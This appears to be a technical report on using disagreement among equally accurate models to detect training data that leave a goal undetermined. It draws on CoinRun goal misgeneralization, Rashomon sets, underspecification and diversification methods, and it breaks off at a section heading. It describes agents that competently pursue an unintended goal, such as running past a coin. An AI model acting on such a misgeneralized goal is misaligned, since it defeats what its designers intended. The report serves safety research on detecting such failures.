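# Using disagreement among equally accurate models to detect underdetermined goals

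## How training data can leave a goal undetermined

The examples or rewards used to train a machine learning system often fit more than one goal. A goal is underdetermined when another goal fits the training data equally well but calls for different behaviour elsewhere. One proposed check is to train or find many models that fit the data equally well and see whether they behave differently in new situations. The video game CoinRun shows both why such a check might be useful and how it can fail.

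*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game for measuring how well trained agents handle levels that were not in their training. The agent is a program that controls the game's character. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The agent gets reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains it to maximize, only for reaching the coin.

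When the coin is always at the right end of the level, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same moves and earn the same reward, so more training on such levels cannot distinguish between the two goals. They lead to different moves only on levels where the coin is somewhere else.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on game levels where a coin always sat against the wall at the right end. In the test, the coin lay at a random spot within reach. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

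This is surprisingly hard to see from the raw score. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, their agent picked up the displaced coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. An untrained policy that moved rightward at random got the coin 55.50% of the time, because most of the coins were on the way. In one level the trained agent jumped up and down against the right wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

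### Goal misgeneralization

Armstrong and colleagues also give a compact formal definition. Let $R$ be the intended reward and $R'$ some other reward. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of training environments and $\mathcal{E}'$ a set of new ones that are out of distribution, meaning of a different kind or mix. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and $\pi^R|_{\mathcal{E}}$ stands for a policy that maximizes expected $R$ on $\mathcal{E}$. An agent with policy $\pi$ misgeneralizes its goal if there is an $R'$ such that

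$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}} \quad\text{and}\quad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

The agent's behavior in training is consistent with maximizing either $R$ or $R'$, but in the new environments it is consistent only with maximizing $R'$. In CoinRun, $R$ rewards collecting the coin and $R'$ rewards reaching the right end of the level.

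Goal misgeneralization differs from loss of skill in that the model still behaves competently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. In training, the agent can follow an expert bot that knows the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost the skill and got stuck. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles well, but it followed the bot and collected repeated penalties. The paper's definition therefore requires that the model still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. The model's behaviour must also be consistent with some goal, but the model need not have an inner representation of that goal or a desire for it.

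These definitions are less precise than they look. Langosco and colleagues require low reward and behaviour that is better explained by a goal-directed agent than by an undirected one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls this "semi-formal" because it doesn't specify what counts as low. The version above avoids that threshold, but only by leaving the tolerance for "$\approx$" unspecified.

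Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly chosen reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with the coin experiment. The CoinRun reward was correct throughout, but the agent scores badly on that same reward despite being trained on it. An agent that exploits a bad reward scores well on it.

Training can leave a goal undetermined even if the intended goal and the wrong one sometimes conflict. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training in which a share $\alpha$ of the levels are distinguishing situations, where pursuing the wrong goal reduces the intended reward. They scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that training finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses nothing on the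 ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, this policy counts as a successful result of training.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the general situation "goal-environment ambiguity" and proves that training in an ambiguous environment may produce goal misgeneralization. In practice, outcomes vary between environments. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved generalization. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, agents kept using location as a cue until the region that could hold the cheese was quite large.

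### From the Rashomon effect to underspecification

Statisticians encountered a version of this problem much earlier. Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. An analyst looking for the best equation that uses five of 30 variables has about 140,000 candidates, and many usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman sketched three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so each equation implies that a different set of variables matters.

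Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, with new random initial weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. The method in this report uses the same basic procedure of changing the seed (the number that fixes the random choices of a training run), retraining, and comparing the resulting models.

This work led to two terms. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose loss or error is within a stated tolerance of a reference model's. Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same input. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the number of near-optimal models from how much they disagree.

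Breiman worried mainly about conflicting explanations. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) studied conflicting predictions, which can directly affect people. On a well-known dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, they found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for over 17% of individuals.

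Neither idea fully covers the CoinRun problem. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, note that both concern data of the same kind as the training data. On ordinary levels, a coin-seeking agent and a right-going agent make the same moves, so comparing them there would show no difference. The cause can also differ. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces the Rashomon effect largely to noise in the outcomes and expects less of it where the right answer is certain. But the CoinRun reward is not noisy. Its cause is ambiguous because two features always occur together, and no amount of clean data of the same kind would resolve that ambiguity.

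In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to systems built for real use. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently on other data, because the pipeline can't select the good ones.

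Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model, with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people $I$ follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I.$$

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. For example, $\beta = 1.3$ per day with $D = 1$ day and $\beta = 0.4$ per day with $D = 10$ days both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day and the same early curve. But infections peak at about 3% of the population in the first case and about 40% in the second.

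Nobody can write down the equivalent solutions for a neural network this way, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them. They retrained each system with small changes, usually just a new random seed, checked that the results were about equally accurate, and then ran stress tests on data chosen to differ from the training data. Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images. Ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in retinal photographs varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

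The variation between models suggests that the training data left the choice of features undetermined. If the data had simply favoured the wrong feature, identically trained models would probably share the same defect. Instead, some were better than others, for reasons that ordinary testing could not reveal. This is weaker evidence about goals, because average accuracy on the pixelated images fell to about 20%, and classifiers that mostly fail can differ without having different goals.

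### Many rewards for the same conduct

The same gap appears in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. A reward that is constant everywhere, for example, is compatible with any behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why this inference fails. Some differences between rewards are only notational. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to the reward in every state, changes no decision in any environment. The differences that matter are between rewards that explain the observed behavior equally well but would lead to different behavior elsewhere. Amin and Singh call this *experimental* unidentifiability because a new experiment can remove it.

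Their example is a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. The agent may find only $x$ rewarding, or it may also find another square $y$ mildly rewarding and pass through it whenever doing so adds no steps. Watching the agent longer in the same maze won't distinguish these possibilities, but moving the walls can. In one rebuilt maze, $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4, and the agent's choice of $y$ shows how it trades one against the other.

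*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that a reward can remain ambiguous even with infinite data, and gives a test for when this matters. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward $R$ would generate and $g(R)$ the outcome that the reward will be used to compute. The ambiguity is harmless if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$. In CoinRun, let $f$ give the optimal policy on levels with the coin at the right end. A reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the right end then produce the same data. The ambiguity between them is harmless if $g$ gives the optimal policy on more levels of that kind, but not if the coin can be anywhere, because the two rewards then favor different policies.

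Langosco and colleagues themselves draw the parallel with inverse reinforcement learning. The observer in inverse reinforcement learning does not know the reward, whereas the CoinRun designers knew it exactly and still could not tell from good training scores which goal the agent had learned.

### What disagreement proves and agreement does not

If two models trained with the same procedure on the same data fit that data equally well but act differently on some input, then the data and procedure did not determine the behaviour on that input, since they produced both models. One such pair is enough to show this, even if nobody knows the right answer. If the models come from different procedures, their disagreement shows only that the data did not determine the behaviour. The disagreement does not show which model is right, or whether either is. It also does not show that the models have different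 goals, since one may just have lost its skill on that input.

Suppose two CoinRun agents with perfect training scores are tested on a level with the coin placed halfway along. One turns back for the coin and the other runs on. The designers can conclude that their training levels didn't determine whether the goal was to get the coin or to keep running, and they can use this new level to specify which they want. In an actual experiment, Armstrong and colleagues recovered both goals as candidate rewards, using the training levels and unrewarded views of the new ones.

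A looser case involves two parts of a single agent. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it reached it. "Go to the wall" and "keep going right" had also coincided in training, and the critic had learned the first goal while the actor had learned the second.

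Agreement among models supports a much weaker conclusion than disagreement does. If every sampled model acts the same way at an input, the data may have determined that behaviour, or the models may share a bias that produced it. In CoinRun, several agents might all jump over a familiar kind of obstacle because agents that failed to do so in training died and earned no reward. The agents might also all run past a displaced coin. Nothing in the training levels favoured this over fetching the coin, yet Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across multiple seeds. This second case is a shared shortcut, meaning that every model has learned the same unintended rule. The spread, or how much the models differ, would be close to zero in both cases.

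Shah and colleagues' account of training explains why retraining with new seeds can fail to reveal an undetermined goal. When two solutions fit the data, which one training produces depends on random effects and on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. A new seed changes the random effects but not the bias. Suppose each run ends in "go right" with probability $p$ and otherwise in "get the coin". Ten independent runs all agree with probability $p^{10} + (1-p)^{10}$. For $p = 0.5$, this is about 0.2%, so agreement would be strong evidence against an even split. For $p = 0.99$, it is about 90%, so we should expect ten matching agents even though the data still permit either goal.

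Some evidence suggests that the training procedure influences which goal an agent learns. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 out-of-distribution environments, and presents a method for predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from its pipeline. The method fits the results well, which would be hard to achieve if the goal an agent learned were mostly due to chance.

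Even when the training data determine a model's behaviour, it may be the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they found suspicious. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, perhaps adding information that the rest of the image lacked, so the most accurate model on such data has to use it. Networks retrained with a hundred different seeds would probably all rely on the ink.

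## Defining and sampling the set of equally accurate models

Comparing equally accurate models requires a rule for which models count as equally accurate and a way to obtain some of them. Both choices affect how much disagreement appears.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, state the rule in a convenient form. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, $f_0$ a reference model from that class, and $\mathrm{err}(f)$ the share of test items that $f$ gets wrong. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the Rashomon set is

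$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathrm{err}(f) \le \mathrm{err}(f_0) + \varepsilon \}.$$

If $f_0$ gets 5% of the items wrong and $\varepsilon$ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model in $\mathcal{F}$ that gets at most 6% wrong.

### Reference model, error measure and model class

The reference is usually defined as the best model in the class. Nobody knows which model that is, so researchers use the best one they can find, as Ewald, Binder and colleagues note in *CASHomon Sets* (2026). The reference therefore depends partly on which models they happen to find.

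An experiment in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much luck can raise the best score in a large batch of models. The batch contained 10,000 decision trees, which classify an item through a series of tests on its features. In the artificial data, the labels of half the points were in effect coin flips, so no classifier could expect to get more than about 75% right. The best tree scored 78.2%. With 2,000 test points, about 1,000 of them coin flips, the standard error of a score is about 0.8 percentage points, so this tree was about four standard errors above the ceiling. That is roughly how high the luckiest of 10,000 independent scores should be.

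The tolerance in that experiment was 10 points, so the inflated reference had little effect. With a tolerance of 1 point, the cutoff would have been 77.2%, and a typical tree that had learned everything there was to learn would have fallen below it. Designers who already have a model to deploy can avoid this problem by using that model as the reference and scoring it on fresh data.

The choice of error measure also affects which models are in the set. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but different losses, if the loss takes confidence into account and one classifier is far more confident in its mistakes. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish et al., 2026) scores a decision tree by its number of mistakes plus a penalty for each leaf (an end point of the tree), so an accurate but complicated tree can fall outside the set. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated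 Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) uses a definition with several measures, each with its own tolerance. Each added measure shrinks the set and lets designers express more of what they want.

That last definition compares models in pairs, so it needs no reference. But then model A can match B, and B can match C, while A and C differ by twice the tolerance. A fixed reference prevents this drift.

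Most work draws the set from one class of model, such as decision trees or one neural network architecture. Ewald and colleagues instead include several classes and also vary the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the depth of a tree. They found that the amount of disagreement can change when the set spans several classes, and that the features a model relies on can vary substantially from one class to another.

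A wider class $\mathcal{F}$ gives more chances to find an alternative goal, but a disagreement within it is less informative about any particular training procedure. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible function, then for any input outside the data and any possible answer, some equally accurate model gives that answer, so every goal looks undetermined. The check is only useful if $\mathcal{F}$ is roughly the class of models that the designers might have ended up with.

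### How small a tolerance can be

Recent papers use very different tolerances. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* uses ten values between 0.1 and 3 points, whereas Frohnapfel and colleagues use 10 points. Ewald and colleagues also allow a tolerance relative to the reference model's error. This is awkward for very accurate models, because 10% of a 0.1% error rate is only 0.01 points.

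The size of the test set limits how small a meaningful tolerance can be. Suppose two models take the same test of $n$ items, and exactly one of them is right on a share $d$ of the items. Score an item $+1$ if only the first model is right, $-1$ if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the difference in accuracy, $\Delta$, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

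With $n = 10{,}000$ and $d = 4\%$, the standard error is 0.2 points. A measured gap of 0.3 points is therefore compatible with no real gap, and a tolerance of 0.1 points selects models mostly by luck. Reducing the standard error to half that tolerance would take 160,000 test items.

Many test sets are much smaller than 10,000 items. One dataset in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* has 1,000 test items, so the smallest tolerance there is one extra mistake. Banerjee and colleagues use a tolerance of 3 points on a test of 408 sentence pairs, or about 12 extra mistakes. If two of their models differed on 10% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 1.6 points, so even this fairly loose tolerance is only about twice the standard error.

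A looser tolerance is not always safer, because it admits poorly trained models, whose strange behaviour in new situations may only reflect a lack of skill. It can also discard evidence that the training data contain. As in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' analysis, if the coin is out of place in only 2% of CoinRun levels, a tolerance of 3 points admits agents that always ignore the coin. A sensible minimum is about two standard errors, and it's worth repeating the analysis at several tolerances to see whether the conclusion changes.

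### How much the members can disagree

Accuracy limits disagreement on ordinary data. If two classifiers give different labels to an item that has one correct label, at least one of them is wrong. With only two labels, exactly one is wrong, so for classifiers with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$,

$$P(\text{disagree}) = e_1 + e_2 - 2\,P(\text{both wrong}) \le e_1 + e_2.$$

Two classifiers that each have error $e$ can disagree on at most $2e$ of inputs. Two models with 95% accuracy can therefore disagree on at most 10% of inputs, and they reach 10% only if they never err on the same input. Any two members of the Rashomon set can disagree on at most $2(\mathrm{err}(f_0) + \varepsilon)$ of inputs.

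Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, extend this to any number of models. If $r$ out of $K$ models misclassify an item, then $r(K - r)$ pairs disagree about it. The total is largest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over the items. Let $\mu$ be the average number of models that misclassify an item, and $\delta$ the fractional part of $\mu$. The average agreement between pairs is then at least

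$$1 - \frac{\mu(K-\mu) - \delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2}.$$

For $K = 2$ and $e$ below one half, this gives back the limit of $2e$ on disagreement.

Real models can agree far more than in this worst case. Singh and Castillo built 78 scoring systems for predicting whether people released from prisons in Catalonia would return. The systems they started from were wrong on about 35% of test cases. At that error rate, the formula allows agreement as low as 54% for 78 models, but actual agreement was 91%. The models used quite different weights and still made mostly the same mistakes, possibly because they all had to meet extra conditions, such as never lowering a person's score for an adverse factor.

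None of this carries over to new situations. Inputs that never occur in the training distribution contribute nothing to the error rate, so two models can disagree on all of them and remain equally accurate. Under a milder shift, where no input becomes more than $w$ times as common as it was in training, disagreement is at most $2ew$. For a kind of level that never occurred in training, $w$ is infinite, so this bound sets no limit.

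Classifiers with no errors can't disagree at all on ordinary data, however many of them one trains. (Agents have a little more freedom, since two different routes to the coin can earn the same reward.)

### Listing every member

For some simple model classes, an algorithm can find the whole set. This is hard even for small decision trees because there are so many of them. Heile and colleagues cite a figure of about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees for 20 yes-or-no features and four levels of questions.

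Exact algorithms avoid checking every possible tree one by one. They build trees from the top and drop a question as soon as no completion of the tree below it could stay within the tolerance. The time and memory they need still grow exponentially with the depth of the trees and the number of features. Heile and colleagues' algorithm, PRAXIS, replaces the exact calculation with a quick estimate of how well each partial tree can be completed. Its running time is only a polynomial multiple of the number of trees in the set. It can miss a tree when the estimate is too pessimistic, but in their tests it recovered almost the whole set.

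A complete list makes agreement much more informative. If every tree on it treats an input the same way, then no tree in that class and within that tolerance treats the input differently. But nobody can make such a list for a large neural network.

Listing every model in the set is often unnecessary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes listing the set from finding its extremes directly. For example, to learn whether a class of models determines the label of one input $x$, it is enough to find the most accurate model in the class that labels $x$ differently from $f_0$. If that model falls outside the tolerance, all models in the set agree on $x$. Marx and colleagues calculated exact results of this general kind for linear classifiers.

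Such searches can also be slow. Singh and Castillo gave a commercial solver two hours for each search among their scoring systems, and it did not prove that its answer was the best. For neural networks, the nearest equivalent is to train a second model to disagree with the first.

### Retraining

The usual method for neural networks is simpler. Researchers train a model with a new seed, keep it if it falls within the tolerance, and repeat. Each model requires a full training run, but the sample reflects how often the training procedure produces each kind of model, which is what matters for predicting the next run.

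Banerjee and colleagues collected 100 models this way for each of several tasks. They started every run from the same pretrained language model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the task. For some tasks, the seed set the initial weights of a small added output layer, the order of the data and the dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training. For others, they froze most of the network and trained only small added components. All the models therefore inherited whatever the pretrained model had already learned, including any shortcuts.

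*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* varies three sources of randomness (initial weights, data order and dropout) separately and then all together, with 100 models each time. On three datasets of numerical features, changing the initial weights gave the widest range of accuracies. For recordings of spoken letters, with batches of 32, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 points, compared with 1.2 for data order and 0.9 for dropout. Fewer of the models with different initial weights fell within any given tolerance of the best one, but those that did had higher ambiguity, the share of test inputs on which at least two of the models disagree. Changing everything at once gave about the same result as changing only the initial weights.

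So a large set of models is not necessarily varied, and someone who reshuffles the data but keeps the initial weights will probably underestimate the disagreement. This was less clear for images, where the sources of randomness differed little. It's hard to know why, because the image experiments also used a different type of network.

Changing the seed may not be enough for other kinds of model. In Frohnapfel and colleagues' artificial data, 10,000 trees trained on the same 8,000 points missed much of the disagreement in the coin-flip region, even though their settings varied. A set of 200 trees came much closer to the truth when each was trained on its own 800 points, drawn at random with replacement from the same 8,000. This method, called bootstrapping, also worked well on US census data about employment. It probably helps because growing a tree involves few random choices. Banerjee and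 colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that bootstrapping may add nothing for deep networks, which already vary plenty because of their initial weights.

Bootstrapping can leave out the few examples that distinguish one goal from another. A resample as large as the original dataset omits about 37% of the original items on average. If only a handful of CoinRun levels have the coin out of place, some resamples will contain none of them, and agents trained on those resamples may learn a goal that training on the full data would have discouraged. Scoring every agent on the full data helps only if failing those few levels lowers an agent's score by more than the tolerance.

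Varying hyperparameters brings in still more kinds of model, but many runs fail. Ewald and colleagues reduce this waste with a statistical model that predicts the error of untried settings. Their algorithm trains models with the settings that would most reduce uncertainty about which settings give an error within the tolerance, while updating its estimate of the best achievable error. The sample still contains only models that some combination of the chosen settings would produce.

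### Perturbing one trained network

Several methods use less compute by starting from a single trained network and making small changes to it. One applies dropout after training, so that each random choice of units to switch off gives a slightly different model without further training.

*Model Stealing through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) uses dropout to study stolen models, which an attacker trains to copy the answers of somebody else's model. It samples 5,000 variants of each copy at each of ten dropout rates, from 1% to 10%. Producing that many variants by retraining would take 50,000 training runs per copy. But higher dropout rates can damage the model. On one income-prediction task, agreement with the original model fell visibly as the rate rose, so each variant needs the same accuracy check as a retrained model.

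The results also show that using many variants can be misleading. For predicting whether people had moved house in the past year, with dropout rates of at most 3%, up to 100% of individuals got a conflicting prediction from at least one variant. Yet each variant differed from the unperturbed copy on at most a tiny share of individuals. This looks much more like thousands of models each changing a few predictions than like a second coherent rule.

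Another option is to change the weights directly. A random change may ruin accuracy, because the loss rises steeply in some directions. An adversarial search looks for a change that alters a chosen prediction while keeping the loss within the tolerance. According to Baltz and colleagues, this search takes much more computation than dropout.

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles*, avoid creating the variants at all. They use the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights move in each direction. First they find the $m$ most sharply curved directions and put them in the columns of a matrix $U$. For a new input $x$, let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. The score is

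$$\mathcal{E}_m(x) = \left\lVert (I - UU^\top)\, g(x) \right\rVert.$$

Multiplying by $I - UU^\top$ removes the part of the gradient along the sharply curved directions. The remaining part measures how much the prediction would change if the weights moved in directions that barely affect the training loss. For small changes, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the predictions across these nearby models.

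The score overstates the uncertainty if $m$ is too small, because it then includes directions that the data constrain, and it misses directions that the data leave free if $m$ is too large. The main drawback is memory use. Each direction has as many entries as the network has weights, so the 3,000 directions in one of the paper's experiments took as much space as 3,000 copies of the network.

On four datasets of numerical features, the score correlated reasonably well with the actual spread of predictions among 20 retrained networks, with coefficients from 0.50 to 0.87. In a harder test, closer to the CoinRun problem, Madras and colleagues trained networks on photographs of celebrities in which the label always coincided with another attribute, such as wearing eyeglasses. They checked whether the score was higher for photographs that broke this pattern. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and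 1 is perfect, the score's ability to distinguish these photographs was 0.77 when the label was "male" and the other attribute was eyeglasses, but 0.45 when the label was "attractive". The networks did very badly on these photographs, so there was a real problem that the score did not reliably detect.

All of these methods explore only the neighbourhood of one network. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that retraining can reveal separate good solutions that their method cannot. If the networks that go right and those that get the coin lie far apart, with worse networks in between, then small changes to one kind will never produce the other. Disagreement among the variants is still informative as long as they pass the accuracy check, but their agreement is very weak evidence about what another training run would have learned.

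### How many models are enough

For ordinary predictions, a small sample of models can capture most of the disagreement in the full set. Frohnapfel and colleagues compared retrained trees with a complete list of equally accurate trees on COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend. The full set had over two million trees and an ambiguity of 52.04%. A sample of 500 trees, retrained with varied data and settings, reached 47.99%.

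Heile and colleagues' result appears to contradict two earlier papers, which found that bootstrapping misses many members of the set, but both findings can be true. Five hundred trees are at most 0.025% of two million, but most of the missing trees disagree about the same people. In Singh and Castillo's data, for example, disagreement was concentrated among people close to the cutoff between the two predictions. Many models change the predictions for such people, so a small sample is enough to identify them.

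Averages also stabilize quickly as models are added. Banerjee and colleagues used groups of models to decide which predictions a person should review. On one task, about 40% of mistaken predictions went unreviewed with a single model, about 25% with three, and about 15% with all 100. Most of the improvement came from the first ten or so models.

Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If a fraction $q$ of training runs produces some behaviour, the probability of seeing it at least once in $N$ independent runs is

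$$1 - (1 - q)^N.$$

An unusual outcome has turned up in about 1 in 500 retrained maze agents. At that rate ($q = 1/500$), 100 runs would have only an 18% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance would take about 1,500. If no run shows the outcome, the same formula bounds its rate, and the last column below gives the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-500 behaviour | Highest rate compatible with never seeing it |
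|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2% | 26% |
| 100 | 18% | 3% |
| 500 | 63% | 0.6% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 0.2% |

The COMPAS result concerns ordinary test cases, where many members of the set disagree about the same close calls, so it shouldn't reassure anyone worried about a rare goal. An agent with an unusual goal might match the others on every ordinary level and behave differently only in a new situation, and the difference would show up only if that agent were in the sample. Frohnapfel and colleagues also note that retraining tends to leave out unlikely models, whereas every tree counts equally in the full list.

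Whether 100 runs are enough depends on the purpose. They may be plenty for a single deployment, because a behaviour that occurs in 1 run in 500 is unlikely to affect the next model. If the purpose is to show that the data leave a goal open, searching for an example may take less computation than waiting for one to appear by chance.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. One hundred fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model differ only in what fine-tuning can change, so they count as a single sample of anything pretraining has already fixed. Ten runs on each of ten separately pretrained models would often be more informative, if that many models are available.

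## Training models to disagree on purpose

Retraining can miss a goal that the training procedure rarely produces. Diversification methods search for such goals directly by training two or more models to fit the same labelled data but give different answers on unlabelled inputs from new situations.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) used Waterbirds-CC, a set of bird photographs, to compare this approach with ordinary retraining. In the training pictures, every waterbird has a water background and every land bird has a land background, so "classify the bird" and "classify the background" fit the labels equally well. The test pictures also include mismatched backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is a method's accuracy on its worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Two ordinary networks used together reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Keeping only the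 better one, as judged by a few extra labels, gave 36.0%, so probably neither had learned to classify the birds. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that fits the labels, whatever the seed. The paper's method, DivDis, reached 82.4% with two models.

A single network's uncertainty can't replace a second model, because a network that has learned a shortcut can be highly confident exactly where the shortcut fails. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates this with a two-feature example.

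It also matters where the models have to differ. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* reports that methods that reward different predictions on the training data trade accuracy for diversity, as expected from the limit on how much accurate models can disagree. The paper's method instead trains classifiers to extrapolate differently away from that data. DivDis and related methods do this with unlabelled inputs. For CoinRun, these could be pictures of levels with the coin in unusual places, and nobody would have to specify the right move.

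For two models $f_1$ and $f_2$, the training objective has the form

$$L(f_1) + L(f_2) + \alpha\,A(f_1, f_2),$$

where $L$ is the usual loss on the labelled data, $A$ is a penalty computed on the unlabelled data, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The methods differ mainly in their choice of $A$.

### DivDis: statistical independence

DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads. The heads share the network's features, but each makes its own predictions, so each counts as a separate model.

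Lee and colleagues point out that rewarding two heads for opposite answers, the obvious way to make them differ, may not produce a new rule. If one head classifies the background, the other can do the same and reverse its answer on the unlabelled pictures. The two then disagree on all of those pictures while using the same feature.

DivDis therefore aims for independence, so that knowing one head's answer is no help in guessing the other's. Let $P(a,b)$ be the share of unlabelled inputs on which the first head answers $a$ and the second answers $b$, and let $P_1(a)$ and $P_2(b)$ be the shares for each head alone. In practice DivDis estimates these from the predicted probabilities. The penalty is the mutual information,

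$$A_{\text{DivDis}} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P_1(a)\,P_2(b)}.$$

The penalty is zero when the two heads' answers are independent. If both heads answer "waterbird" half the time, the penalty is $\log 2$ whether one head always copies the other or always reverses it. A head that gives the same answer to everything would also be independent of the other, so DivDis adds a second penalty when a head's overall mix of answers differs from an expected mix, usually that of the training labels.

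Someone then has to choose between the heads, which Lee and colleagues do by requesting labels for the inputs on which the heads' predictions differ most. On pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck, one label was enough to find the better head. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

### D-BAT: maximal disagreement

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, use separate networks and train them one after another, because they found joint training unstable. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first network in the usual way. The second must fit the labelled data and disagree with the first on as many unlabelled inputs as possible. If $p_i(x)$ is the probability that model $i$ assigns to class 1, the penalty is the average over unlabelled inputs of

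$$A_{\text{D-BAT}}(x) = -\log\big[\,p_1(x)(1-p_2(x)) + (1-p_1(x))\,p_2(x)\,\big].$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the two models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both models assign 90% to class 1, the penalty is about 1.7. If the second model assigns 90% to class 0 instead, the penalty falls to about 0.2. If both models assign 100% to the same class, the penalty is infinite.

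Pagliardini and colleagues prove for a simplified case that when two features predict the label equally well and the first model uses one, the second model will use the other. The proof assumes unlabelled inputs in which the features occur in new combinations. In experiments, an ordinary network trained on coloured digits, where colour and shape always matched, scored 12.3% when the colours were random. The better of two D-BAT models scored 90.2%. On pictures that paired a digit with a car or truck, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0%, which is chance, to 73.3%. Accuracy rose only to 58.0% when the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things instead of vehicles.

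### ACE: disagreement on selected inputs

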